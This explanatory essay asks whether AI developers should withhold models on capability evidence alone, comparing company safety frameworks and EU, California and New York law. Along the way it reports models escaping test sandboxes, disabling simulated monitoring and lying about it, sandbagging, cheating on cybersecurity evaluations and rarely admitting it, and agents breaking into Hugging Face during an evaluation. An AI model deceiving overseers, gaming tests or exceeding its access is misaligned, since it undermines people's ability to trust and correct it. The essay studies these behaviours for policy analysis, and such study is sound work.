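# Withholding an AI Model from Release on Capability Evidence Alone

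## What does it mean to withhold a model on capability evidence alone?

Companies that build advanced AI models test them before release, and the results can give reasons both for and against releasing them. Suppose that, when given a target, a new model can break into well-defended computers by finding previously unknown software flaws and writing the code to exploit them. Suppose also that in every test of its conduct, the model has done what its users asked without misbehaving. May the company release it to the public?

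Withholding a model on capability evidence alone means refusing to release it solely because of what it can do, when the company has no evidence that it tends to do harm unasked. This choice became real in 2026, when the American developer Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic described it as its best-aligned model so far.

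### Ability, tendency and forms of release

Capability evidence shows what a model can do when it or a user tries. For example, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newer model, Mythos 5.2, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in a test by the company.

Disposition (or propensity) is what a model tends to do in ordinary use. Anthropic tested this too, by placing its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software, and setting more than 1,800 tasks, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios. Mythos 5, five months older and weaker at hacking, did so in 39%. So ability can rise while the tendency to overstep falls, at least on this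 measure. (Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than earlier Claude models, which makes its good score a less certain guide to ordinary use.)

Misalignment is a model's disposition to act against the intentions of its developers or users. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, mentions an early chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and hack them, though nobody had intended it to say this.

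Safeguards are measures that lower the risk but leave the capability in place, such as training a model to refuse, filtering requests, monitoring use and vetting users. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters that send risky questions about cybersecurity and some other subjects to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such requests. Fable 5 still has that ability, because the filters only redirect the requests.

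Release comes in degrees. In internal deployment, only the developer uses the model for real work. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, points out that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Limited release gives access to selected, vetted users. General release lets anyone use the model through an app or a programming interface, while the developer keeps the model on its own machines and can change the filters or cut off a customer.

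Publishing open weights goes furthest. The weights are the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it. Bengio and colleagues stress that users can strip the safeguards from such a model more easily, and that the developer cannot recall the copies. A developer may also lose control of the weights by accident. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

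Withholding means not making a finished model generally available. The company may still use the model heavily itself and give a few partners access, and this affects which dangers withholding can reduce.

### Two routes to harm

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists human misuse and misaligned AI as separate kinds of failure. In misuse, a person brings about the harm with the model's help. In model-initiated harm, the model does something damaging that nobody asked for. One can write the expected damage from each, meaning the average over many similar releases, as a product:

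> **Misuse** = number of users × share who intend serious harm × share of those who get past the safeguards × damage per attack

> **Model-initiated harm** = number of uses × chance of a harmful act per use × chance that nobody stops it × damage per act

An example shows how the products behave. All its numbers are invented. A model has 10 million users in a year. One user in a million intends a serious attack, which makes ten people. The safeguards stop nine in ten of them, so on average one attack gets through. (With ten independent attempts at those odds, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%.)

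The other route is harm the model causes on its own. Each person uses the model 100 times in the year, for a billion uses in all. The model commits a seriously harmful act on its own once in 100 million uses, which makes ten such acts, and monitoring catches nine. The release therefore leads to two harmful events a year, one by each route.

Suppose the developer then perfects the model's disposition, so that it never again does harm without being asked to. The second product falls to zero, and the total drops from two events to one. Improving the model's disposition can't lower the total any further, because the remaining attack comes from a person who wanted to carry it out. To reduce the total to one attack in a hundred years, the developer would need safeguards that stop 999 out of 1,000 attackers, or far fewer users, or a less capable model.

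The form of release changes the misuse figure enormously. The table keeps the invented rate of one attacker per million users:

| Form of release | Users | Would-be attackers | Share who get past safeguards | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 10 million | 10 | up to all | up to 10 |
| General, with safeguards | 10 million | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 |
| Internal only, no safeguards | 2,000 | 0.002 | all | 0.002 |
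| Limited, safeguards lifted | 1,000 | 0.001 | all | 0.001 |

The constant rate is a simplification. Would-be attackers have more reason than most people to seek entry to a small program, though vetting is meant to keep them out. But even if they were a hundred times as common among the 1,000 vetted users, limited release without safeguards would produce only a tenth of the attacks that general release with safeguards does. Anthropic has built its product line on this difference between limited and general release. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everybody, while organizations must apply for Mythos.

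Withholding reduces model-initiated harm less than it reduces misuse. If the 2,000 employees in the table each use the model 10,000 times a year, that makes 20 million uses and, at the earlier rate, 0.2 harmful acts a year. If monitoring inside the company catches only half of them, 0.1 get through. Compared with general release, internal deployment then cuts misuse by a factor of 500 but model-initiated harm by a factor of only 10. Each act may also do more damage. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal research system may be able to run code on company servers or alter production systems, which an outside chatbot cannot do. A company worried about its model's disposition would therefore have to restrict its own use as well.

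### Which evidence bears on which term

Capability evidence bears on the damage term in both products and on the chance that nobody stops a harmful act, since some of the relevant abilities are abilities to evade oversight. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated monitoring and then gave false accounts of what they had done.

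Evidence about a model's disposition bears mainly on one term, the chance of a harmful act per use. It is indispensable for judging whether a model would cause harm of its own accord. Bengio and colleagues write that dangerous capabilities are not sufficient for loss of control, the scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control. A system must also have a propensity to use those capabilities against human intentions, and the risk depends too on its access, its permissions and how critical the systems it touches are. This is the best reason to demand evidence of a bad disposition. They also allow, however, that a person could direct a system to undermine control. The harmful intention therefore need not come from the model, and in cases of misuse it comes from the user.

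A good disposition protects somewhat against bad users, because a model that recognizes and refuses malicious requests lowers the share of attackers who get through. *Claude Mythos* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's safety report, relays a hopeful version of this argument, that a sufficiently intelligent model can tell which users are malicious and help only the others. Mowshowitz sees some value in it but replies that an attacker can break a task into small requests, and that many requests look identical whatever the intent behind them. A security engineer and a burglar may both ask whether a given flaw is exploitable. The reply seems right for hacking. Either way, settling the question requires evidence from people trying to trick the model into helping them, which a test of whether the model oversteps when left to itself does not provide.

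The remaining terms concern people and institutions. The number of users depends on the form of release. No test of the model can reveal how many of them intend serious harm, and that number may rise as word spreads of what the model can do. The damage term also needs correcting, because some attackers could have done the same with another tool. Bengio and colleagues use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds to what existing models and technologies already pose. They also warn that small additions, each acceptable by itself, can compound over successive releases.

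### Three rules

A developer or government deciding about release could follow any of three rules.

- **The capability rule:** withhold a model if it is able to cause harm above a set severity, whatever its disposition and safeguards.
- **The disposition rule:** withhold a model only if there is also evidence that it tends towards harmful action.
- **The residual-risk rule:** withhold a model if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds a set level.

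If the invented model's disposition were now perfect and one successful attack caused $100 million in damage, the capability rule would still keep it from the public at any severity threshold below $100 million, while the disposition rule would allow its release. The result under the residual-risk rule would depend on the ceiling. If the ceiling were $10 million in expected damage a year, general release would fail, since one attack a year means $100 million in damage, but it would pass if safeguards stopped 99 attackers in 100. Limited release to the 1,000 vetted users would already pass, with expected damage of $100,000 a year.

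The capability rule requires the least information and does not rely on a filter that may fail. Its weakness is that it treats Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 alike, although the public can do very different things with them. The disposition rule fits the view that there is no reason to restrict a capable, well-behaved model and that the attacker is to blame for an attack. But it omits the misuse product entirely. The residual-risk rule includes every term in both products, so it requires estimates of terms that developers know poorly.

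### The precedent of GPT-2

The first well-known case of withholding was based entirely on fears of misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote coherent paragraphs. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the feared applications: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts, spam and phishing. The company withheld the full 1.5-billion-parameter model and released one about a twelfth the size. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right.

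According to a review of the year by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, many machine-learning researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model as a bid for publicity and a breach of scientific openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt to set a norm. In May OpenAI turned to staged release, publishing a larger version that month and another in August, and sharing the biggest versions with selected partners for study. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. OpenAI also reported that Cornell researchers had found that 72% of readers in one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles.

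The full model came out in November. OpenAI reported that partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown how extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding is weaker than it sounds, because until that day the public had access only to the smaller versions. OpenAI added that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated actors could build such models themselves. In 2026, Mowshowitz calls GPT-2 harmless but considers the concern highly reasonable for its time. On his view, the damage per misuse was small, and the marginal risk was smaller still because other groups could build such models.

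People still disagree about what to learn from the GPT-2 episode. Developers afterwards mostly chose to add safeguards and release their models. In 2025 OpenAI described its handling of GPT-2 as "outsized caution". Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led the company's policy research, objected (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*). Brundage said that releasing the model in steps, and learning at each one, had been sensible given what people knew in 2019, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. Brundage argued that the company's new account set up a burden of proof under which only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger could justify holding a model back.

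## Do company policies and laws require evidence of a bad disposition?

In *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023), 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed that developers test advanced models separately for the ability to cause extreme harm and the propensity to do so. They were concerned with disasters that cause tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or political disruption on the scale of a war between states.

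"Model evaluation for extreme risks" suggests a rule of thumb for combining tests of a model's capabilities and its alignment. Developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming it is misused, misaligned, or both. They don't have to find a malicious user or catch the model misbehaving first.

This assumption determines where the burden of proof lies. Suppose a model can break into power grids, and its developer has tested its disposition. If the model attacked systems during testing that nobody asked it to attack, any sensible rule would block its release. If the tests somehow proved that it never would, its disposition would no longer be a reason to withhold it. The rules give different results when the tests are inconclusive. The disposition rule then allows release because nobody has shown a bad tendency, while the heuristic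 of Shevlane and colleagues forbids it without evidence of a good one.

A developer can still deploy a model labelled "highly dangerous", but only with very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance, from alignment tests, that the model will behave as intended. Those tests include whether the model resists malicious users, so a good disposition also counts a little as protection against misuse. Evidence of dangerous capability therefore puts the burden on the developer to justify deployment with evidence about safeguards and disposition.

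The weight of the burden depends on what counts as "very strong", and the paper gives no figure. Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment tests to be the hardest to build, because a model may behave well in a narrow test but differently when it has a real opportunity to gain influence or avoid shutdown. If no available test can give the required assurance, the developer may not release any sufficiently capable model, and the two-part test becomes the capability rule in practice. If the developer accepts weaker assurance, as companies mostly have, the test becomes a residual-risk rule.

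### Capability sets off the duty

Under its main safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It looks for risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each area has two capability thresholds, High and Critical.

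A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice (anyone with basic technical training) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, High means the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Critical means it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

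These definitions do not include disposition, and OpenAI designs its tests to exclude it. The company measures capability on a version of the model that almost never refuses a request for safety reasons, and gives that version the best available tools. A model that would refuse every harmful request from the public can still cross the threshold, because the threshold depends on what a determined attacker might get out of the model.

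OpenAI does not always require firm evidence of capability either. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for regulators, reports that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. So uncertainty about a model's capabilities also counts against releasing it without extra safeguards.

Google DeepMind bases its *Frontier Safety Framework* on "critical capability levels". The September 2025 version defines these as the levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures. They cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the automation of AI research.

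The companies define their levels by ability even for loss of control, where disposition might be expected to matter most because a model has to act against its overseers. Google DeepMind looks at whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company could no longer rule out the model undermining human control. At the second of OpenAI's three tiers, a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning, and can plant software flaws that survive expert review. OpenAI calls most of these tiers exploratory.

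Ability is a good trigger here because the need to act arises just as evidence of a bad disposition becomes harder to get. If a model cannot evade monitoring, good monitoring would probably reveal a bad disposition before it did much damage. Once the model can evade monitoring, a clean record is weaker evidence, because a model that hides its bad behavior would leave much the same record as one that behaves well. A rule that waited for evidence of a bad disposition would therefore work worst for the models that could do the most harm.

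### Disposition enters as part of the defence

After a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI writes a report on its safeguards against malicious users and against misalignment in the model itself. The company can argue that malicious users cannot extract the dangerous ability, that monitors would catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access.

Against a misaligned model, it can make five kinds of argument:

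- The model cannot carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It applies human values consistently in new situations and shows minimal signs of deception or scheming.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- Human and AI overseers would detect and stop the act.
- The system gives it no channel through which to do damage.

OpenAI requires one or more of these arguments to cover every plausible path to severe harm. Evidence of a good disposition can support the second and third. A developer that relied on the fifth, for example by running the model in a sealed environment with no internet connection, could in principle clear the model even if it knew nothing about the model's disposition or knew it was bad. Relying on the fifth argument is sensible for a laboratory experiment but much harder to sustain for a product that edits files and sends emails for millions of customers.

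The policy's requirements also depend on the route to harm. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. This is consistent with the invented figures earlier, where keeping a model inside the company reduced misuse far more than it reduced model-initiated harm. If a model rated High or Critical can carry out a long attack without human direction, OpenAI also requires a report on misalignment safeguards.

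OpenAI does not need evidence of a bad disposition to impose a standard, but such evidence raises the standard. OpenAI watches for sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in safety tests than under real conditions, and for a tendency to undermine safeguards. If a model sandbags, OpenAI either finds a way to draw out its full ability or assumes a cautious upper bound on it. If a model undermines safeguards, OpenAI's safety argument has to hold up despite that.

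In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A month later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. It kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on hold while it gathered more of this evidence from smaller runs. The lack of sufficient evidence of a good disposition was therefore enough to delay training, before any question of release came up.

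According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework*, most of which dates back to 2023. One part of the rewrite came out in late September, when OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* gave early guidelines for safety cases. These are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough, and aviation and nuclear power also use them. OpenAI called safety cases an aspiration, because rigorous arguments are harder to make about AI models, and was still working on a framework to codify the practice.

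By mid-November, a model had to pass one safety review before it moved from research to staff use and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and relies more on alignment and system-level controls as the model gains access to the outside world. A full replacement for the 2025 framework does not seem to have appeared by early December, so the published thresholds are older than these practices.

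Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues at greater length about disposition. It defends four linked claims: that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, that severe and pervasive undetected misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most of what remains. The third claim rests on four lines of evidence, and Anthropic considers two of them enough to make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one only if they don't share a weakness. Anthropic lists one possible weakness of this kind, that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

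### How firm is the promise to withhold?

All three companies first assess what a model can do, then how much risk remains after safeguards. They differ in how firmly they commit to withholding a model if that risk is too high.

Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI changed its earlier policy of releasing no model above "medium" risk. That rating already took safeguards into account, because OpenAI reran its capability tests on the model with safeguards in place. OpenAI now calls this method flawed, and since 2025 it has assessed each safeguard directly. It also notes in its change log that reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability. OpenAI can therefore release a model rated High to the public if it is satisfied with the safeguards.

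The framework comes close to the capability rule at the Critical threshold. OpenAI must halt further development, whatever the model's disposition, until it has specified what safeguards and security would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI sets that standard itself. GPT-6 Astra, the first model it rated Critical, went on general release in September 2026 after OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient.

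The framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

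The reasoning is based on marginal risk, since strict protections at OpenAI prevent less harm when attackers can already use an equally capable model elsewhere. This reasoning could lower standards step by step. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped nine attackers in ten and a rival's stopped five, OpenAI could drop to six and still be more protective than the rival, but four times as many attackers would get past its safeguards. OpenAI might reasonably conclude that total risk had barely changed, since those attackers could have used the rival's model. The next company could then reason in the same way from OpenAI's new level.

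OpenAI's executives make the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the executives can reject these or decide without them. A board committee can review the executives' decisions, and the full board can reverse them. So even where the policy points clearly to withholding a model, outsiders have to trust the company to apply it.

Anthropic's written commitment has become weaker. Version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless the company had measures in place to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The rule applied to the risk remaining after safeguards, and it required Anthropic to stop if that risk was too high. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for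 the whole industry, and many of the stricter demands are among the recommendations.

Two new instruments take over much of its role. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments, but it commits to pursuing the relevant ones when a model reaches the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic says missing a goal would reflect poorly on the company, but a miss would not by itself stop a release. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in its governance, the power to request outside review of the reports and to approve the reviewers.

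Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, has charged that the new version abandons Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally when it cannot give adequate assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports the charge and a reply from Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, who pointed to costly choices Anthropic had made for safety, including the delay of Mythos. Both can be right, because the delay is evidence that the company is willing to hold a model back, while Calvin's complaint is about what the company is required to do. A company that withholds one model voluntarily is free to decide otherwise about the next.

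Google DeepMind sets a clearer condition for release, at least for misuse. Once a model reaches a critical capability level, the company writes a safety case and makes the model generally available only after an internal governance body finds the case adequate. In 2025, it extended this review to large-scale internal deployment of models with the most advanced AI research abilities. As at OpenAI, the people who approve the case work for the company that wants to sell the model.

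### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act also relies mainly on capability to decide which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The category depends mainly on whether a model matches or exceeds the abilities of the most advanced models. Because ability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

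A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, explains how to do this. Its safety chapter requires signatories to consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. These propensities include misalignment with human intentions, a tendency to deceive, power-seeking and resistance to changes in its goals. Signatories must also consider the model's access to tools and the setting in which people will use it.

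The developer bases its decision on risk tiers that it sets itself. It must define the tiers by capability and may add propensities, estimates of probability or other measures. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable, allowing for a safety margin. If they are not, it must reduce them before going ahead and, where necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it or withdraw it. This is almost exactly the residual-risk rule. Finding none of the bad propensities can lower the estimated risk, but the developer would still have to deal with misuse.

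OpenAI applies the same scheme in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. If residual risk exceeds the acceptable level, the company does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce it to that level. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower threshold than the thousands of casualties in the *Preparedness Framework*. It would therefore apply to a hacking model that could cause a $5 billion outage but nothing worse, while the *Preparedness Framework* might not.

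The European Commission can overrule a developer's judgment without showing that a model is misaligned. The AI Act allows it to request mitigation if an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, and to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect in August 2026. But the Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before release, so a dangerous model can reach the market before the Commission acts.

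### California and New York rely on the companies' own rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires transparency. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model. These developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and how they assess their safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively internally. They must also publish a report when they release a new model.

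California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, though it does not ban deploying a dangerous model. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under the law. If OpenAI knowingly released a model whose residual risk it had found unacceptable, it would violate that framework, and the state's attorney general could sue.

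The protection depends on the developer's framework, and the developer decides what level of risk is acceptable. It can change the framework if it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days. It can also keep its stricter promises in a different document. OpenAI says its *Preparedness Framework* goes beyond current legal requirements in places, and California probably cannot enforce those parts. Calvin similarly accuses Anthropic of writing a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its *Responsible Scaling Policy* and has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

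SB 53 treats the two routes to harm unevenly. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is misuse. It covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a further category covers models that evade the control of their developer or user. The definition probably includes a cyberattack in which a criminal names a target and leaves the rest to the model, but it may exclude one in which the criminal directs the model closely through each step, even though this is one of the most common fears about a model that is good at hacking.

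The law addresses disposition most directly in the duty to report incidents. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if a model deceives it to subvert the developer's controls. The duty applies only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The model may already be in use by the time this happens. The law requires a report but leaves the decision about withdrawal to the developer's framework.

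New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition of amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. The final law, due to apply from January 2027, requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them.

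California's legislature passed a similar ban, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have barred a developer from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

The words "materially enable" in SB 1047 cover misuse, so a prosecutor would not have needed to show that the model had any harmful tendency. But capability alone would not have been enough, because good safeguards could make the remaining risk reasonable. The main difference from SB 53 is that under SB 1047 a court could have decided that a risk was unreasonable even if the developer's own policy allowed it.

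Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, and ignored whether people would use them in high-risk settings. His objection was about which models the bill covered. It doesn't support requiring evidence of a bad disposition, because a small specialized model could be dangerous even if its disposition were good.

The table lists each policy or law under the rule it comes closest to. None is listed under the disposition rule, because none makes action conditional on evidence of a harmful tendency.

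| Instrument | What triggers a duty | Role of disposition | Duty | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High threshold | Capability | One possible part of the safety argument | Add safeguards before release | Residual-risk |
| OpenAI, Critical threshold | Capability | As above, with stronger evidence of alignment required in training since August 2026 | Halt development until safeguard standards exist, then meet them | Capability at first, then residual-risk |
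| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Capability | Not needed to trigger the duty | Do not train or deploy without adequate safeguards | Residual-risk |
| Anthropic, from version 3.0 | Capability thresholds and a reporting schedule | Anthropic argues that dangerous misalignment is unlikely | Publish risk reports and pursue safety goals | Residual-risk, with few firm duties to stop |
| Google DeepMind | Capability | Ability to evade oversight serves as the trigger instead | Get internal approval of a safety case before general release | Residual-risk |
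| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Capability, presumed from training compute | Developers must assess it and may include it in risk tiers | Reduce risk to an acceptable level or keep the model off the market | Residual-risk |
| California, SB 53 | Training compute and revenue | Some deceptive behavior requires a report | Publish and follow a framework | Residual-risk, at a level the developer sets |
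| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Close to SB 53 | Close to SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework | Residual-risk, at a level the developer sets |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Not required | Do not release | Residual-risk, with a legal ban |

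## What can tests of capability and tests of disposition show?

Company policies call for testing capability first and considering disposition afterwards. This order makes sense only if capability tests can be more conclusive than disposition tests. They are, but the gap narrowed in 2026, as the older capability tests became too easy for models and models got better at detecting when they were being tested.

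### Getting a model to do its best

In a dangerous-capability test, a tester gives a model a task that resembles part of a real attack and checks the result. Hacking suits this kind of test well because the tester can give the model a program with a flaw in it and check whether the model produces code that exploits the flaw.

Biology is harder to test, because letting people try to build a weapon with a model's help would be too dangerous. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body, describes threat simulations as one alternative. Novices carry out a simulated version of the key steps, with and without access to the model, and the difference in their success rates is the model's contribution. If 5 of 50 novices succeeded without the model and 20 of 50 succeeded with it, the model would have raised the success rate from 10% to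 40%.

Anthropic describes a related trial in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety report it published about the model. The company asked biology PhD graduates to plan a catastrophic scenario with the model's help. Every plan had critical shortcomings, whereas experts consistently produced largely feasible ones. Partly because of this result, Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of the company's higher biological threshold, which concerns help with weapons far more destructive than COVID-19.

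A model's score depends heavily on how hard testers try to draw out its best performance. This is called elicitation, and it involves better prompts, tools and scaffolding (software that lets the model run commands and check its work). Elicitation makes enough difference that *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Apollo Research, 2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic supplied tools, rewrote prompts after studying the model's failures and usually let it reason at length. Anthropic also tested a version without the usual safeguards, and reported the highest score from any version.

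A model that writes a working exploit under these conditions has the ability, but one that fails may either lack it or have been tested with the wrong prompt, without a tool it needed or for too short a time. Attackers can also make more attempts than testers do. If a model succeeds at a task once in a hundred attempts, ten test runs have about a 90% chance of producing no successes, while an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of at least one. This matters most in hacking, where attackers can often check quickly whether an attempt worked, whereas a failed attempt in biology can take weeks in a laboratory.

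Even careful testers can get the setup wrong. Late in its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what the model could do. It wrote that it was not confident it had found all such problems.

Success needs checking too, because a model that passes a hacking test by looking up the answer has not shown that it can hack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put five leading models through 475 runs each. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that all five cheated. Some looked up answers online, and some probed the evaluation software for hints.

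Some cheating, however, reveals a different ability. AISI had set up one test incorrectly, so no model could solve it. One model kept trying and ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's own evaluation systems. Testers therefore have to read what a model did as well as count its passes. They cannot rely on asking the model, since the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time.

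### When the tests become too easy

A test saturates when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one. The newsletter Understanding AI describes this happening with MMLU, a general-knowledge exam from 2020. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 scored 86.4%, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%.

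Perfect scores are a nuisance in an ordinary benchmark, but in a safety test they rule out the most reassuring result, which is a model failing at something easier than the dangerous task. A model that cannot exploit a simple software flaw almost certainly cannot take over a power grid. If a model exploits every flaw in the test, its limit could be just above the test or far beyond it.

Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview saturated many of the company's most concrete, objectively scored evaluations. The company relied instead on performance trends, which it called noisy and backward-looking, and on the impressions of staff who had used the model, which it called subjective. By August its best task-based tests of AI research ability had saturated as well, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low,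 but with less confidence.

The nonprofit evaluator METR ran into the same limit. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 solved many of METR's hardest tasks, so its estimated time horizon ranged from 5 to 66 hours. If a policy had set its threshold at 40 hours, that estimate would not have shown whether the model exceeded it.

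Greater access does not necessarily settle the question. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low as of February. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models of mid-July and uses extensive private data. METR agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

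Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel. In one trial, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 on a difficult biological task. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, yet no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that this did not cross the higher biological threshold, but asks which number would have. That seems fair to ask, because a threshold is supposed to bind the developer before it knows the result, and it can't if the developer decides afterwards what counts as crossing it.

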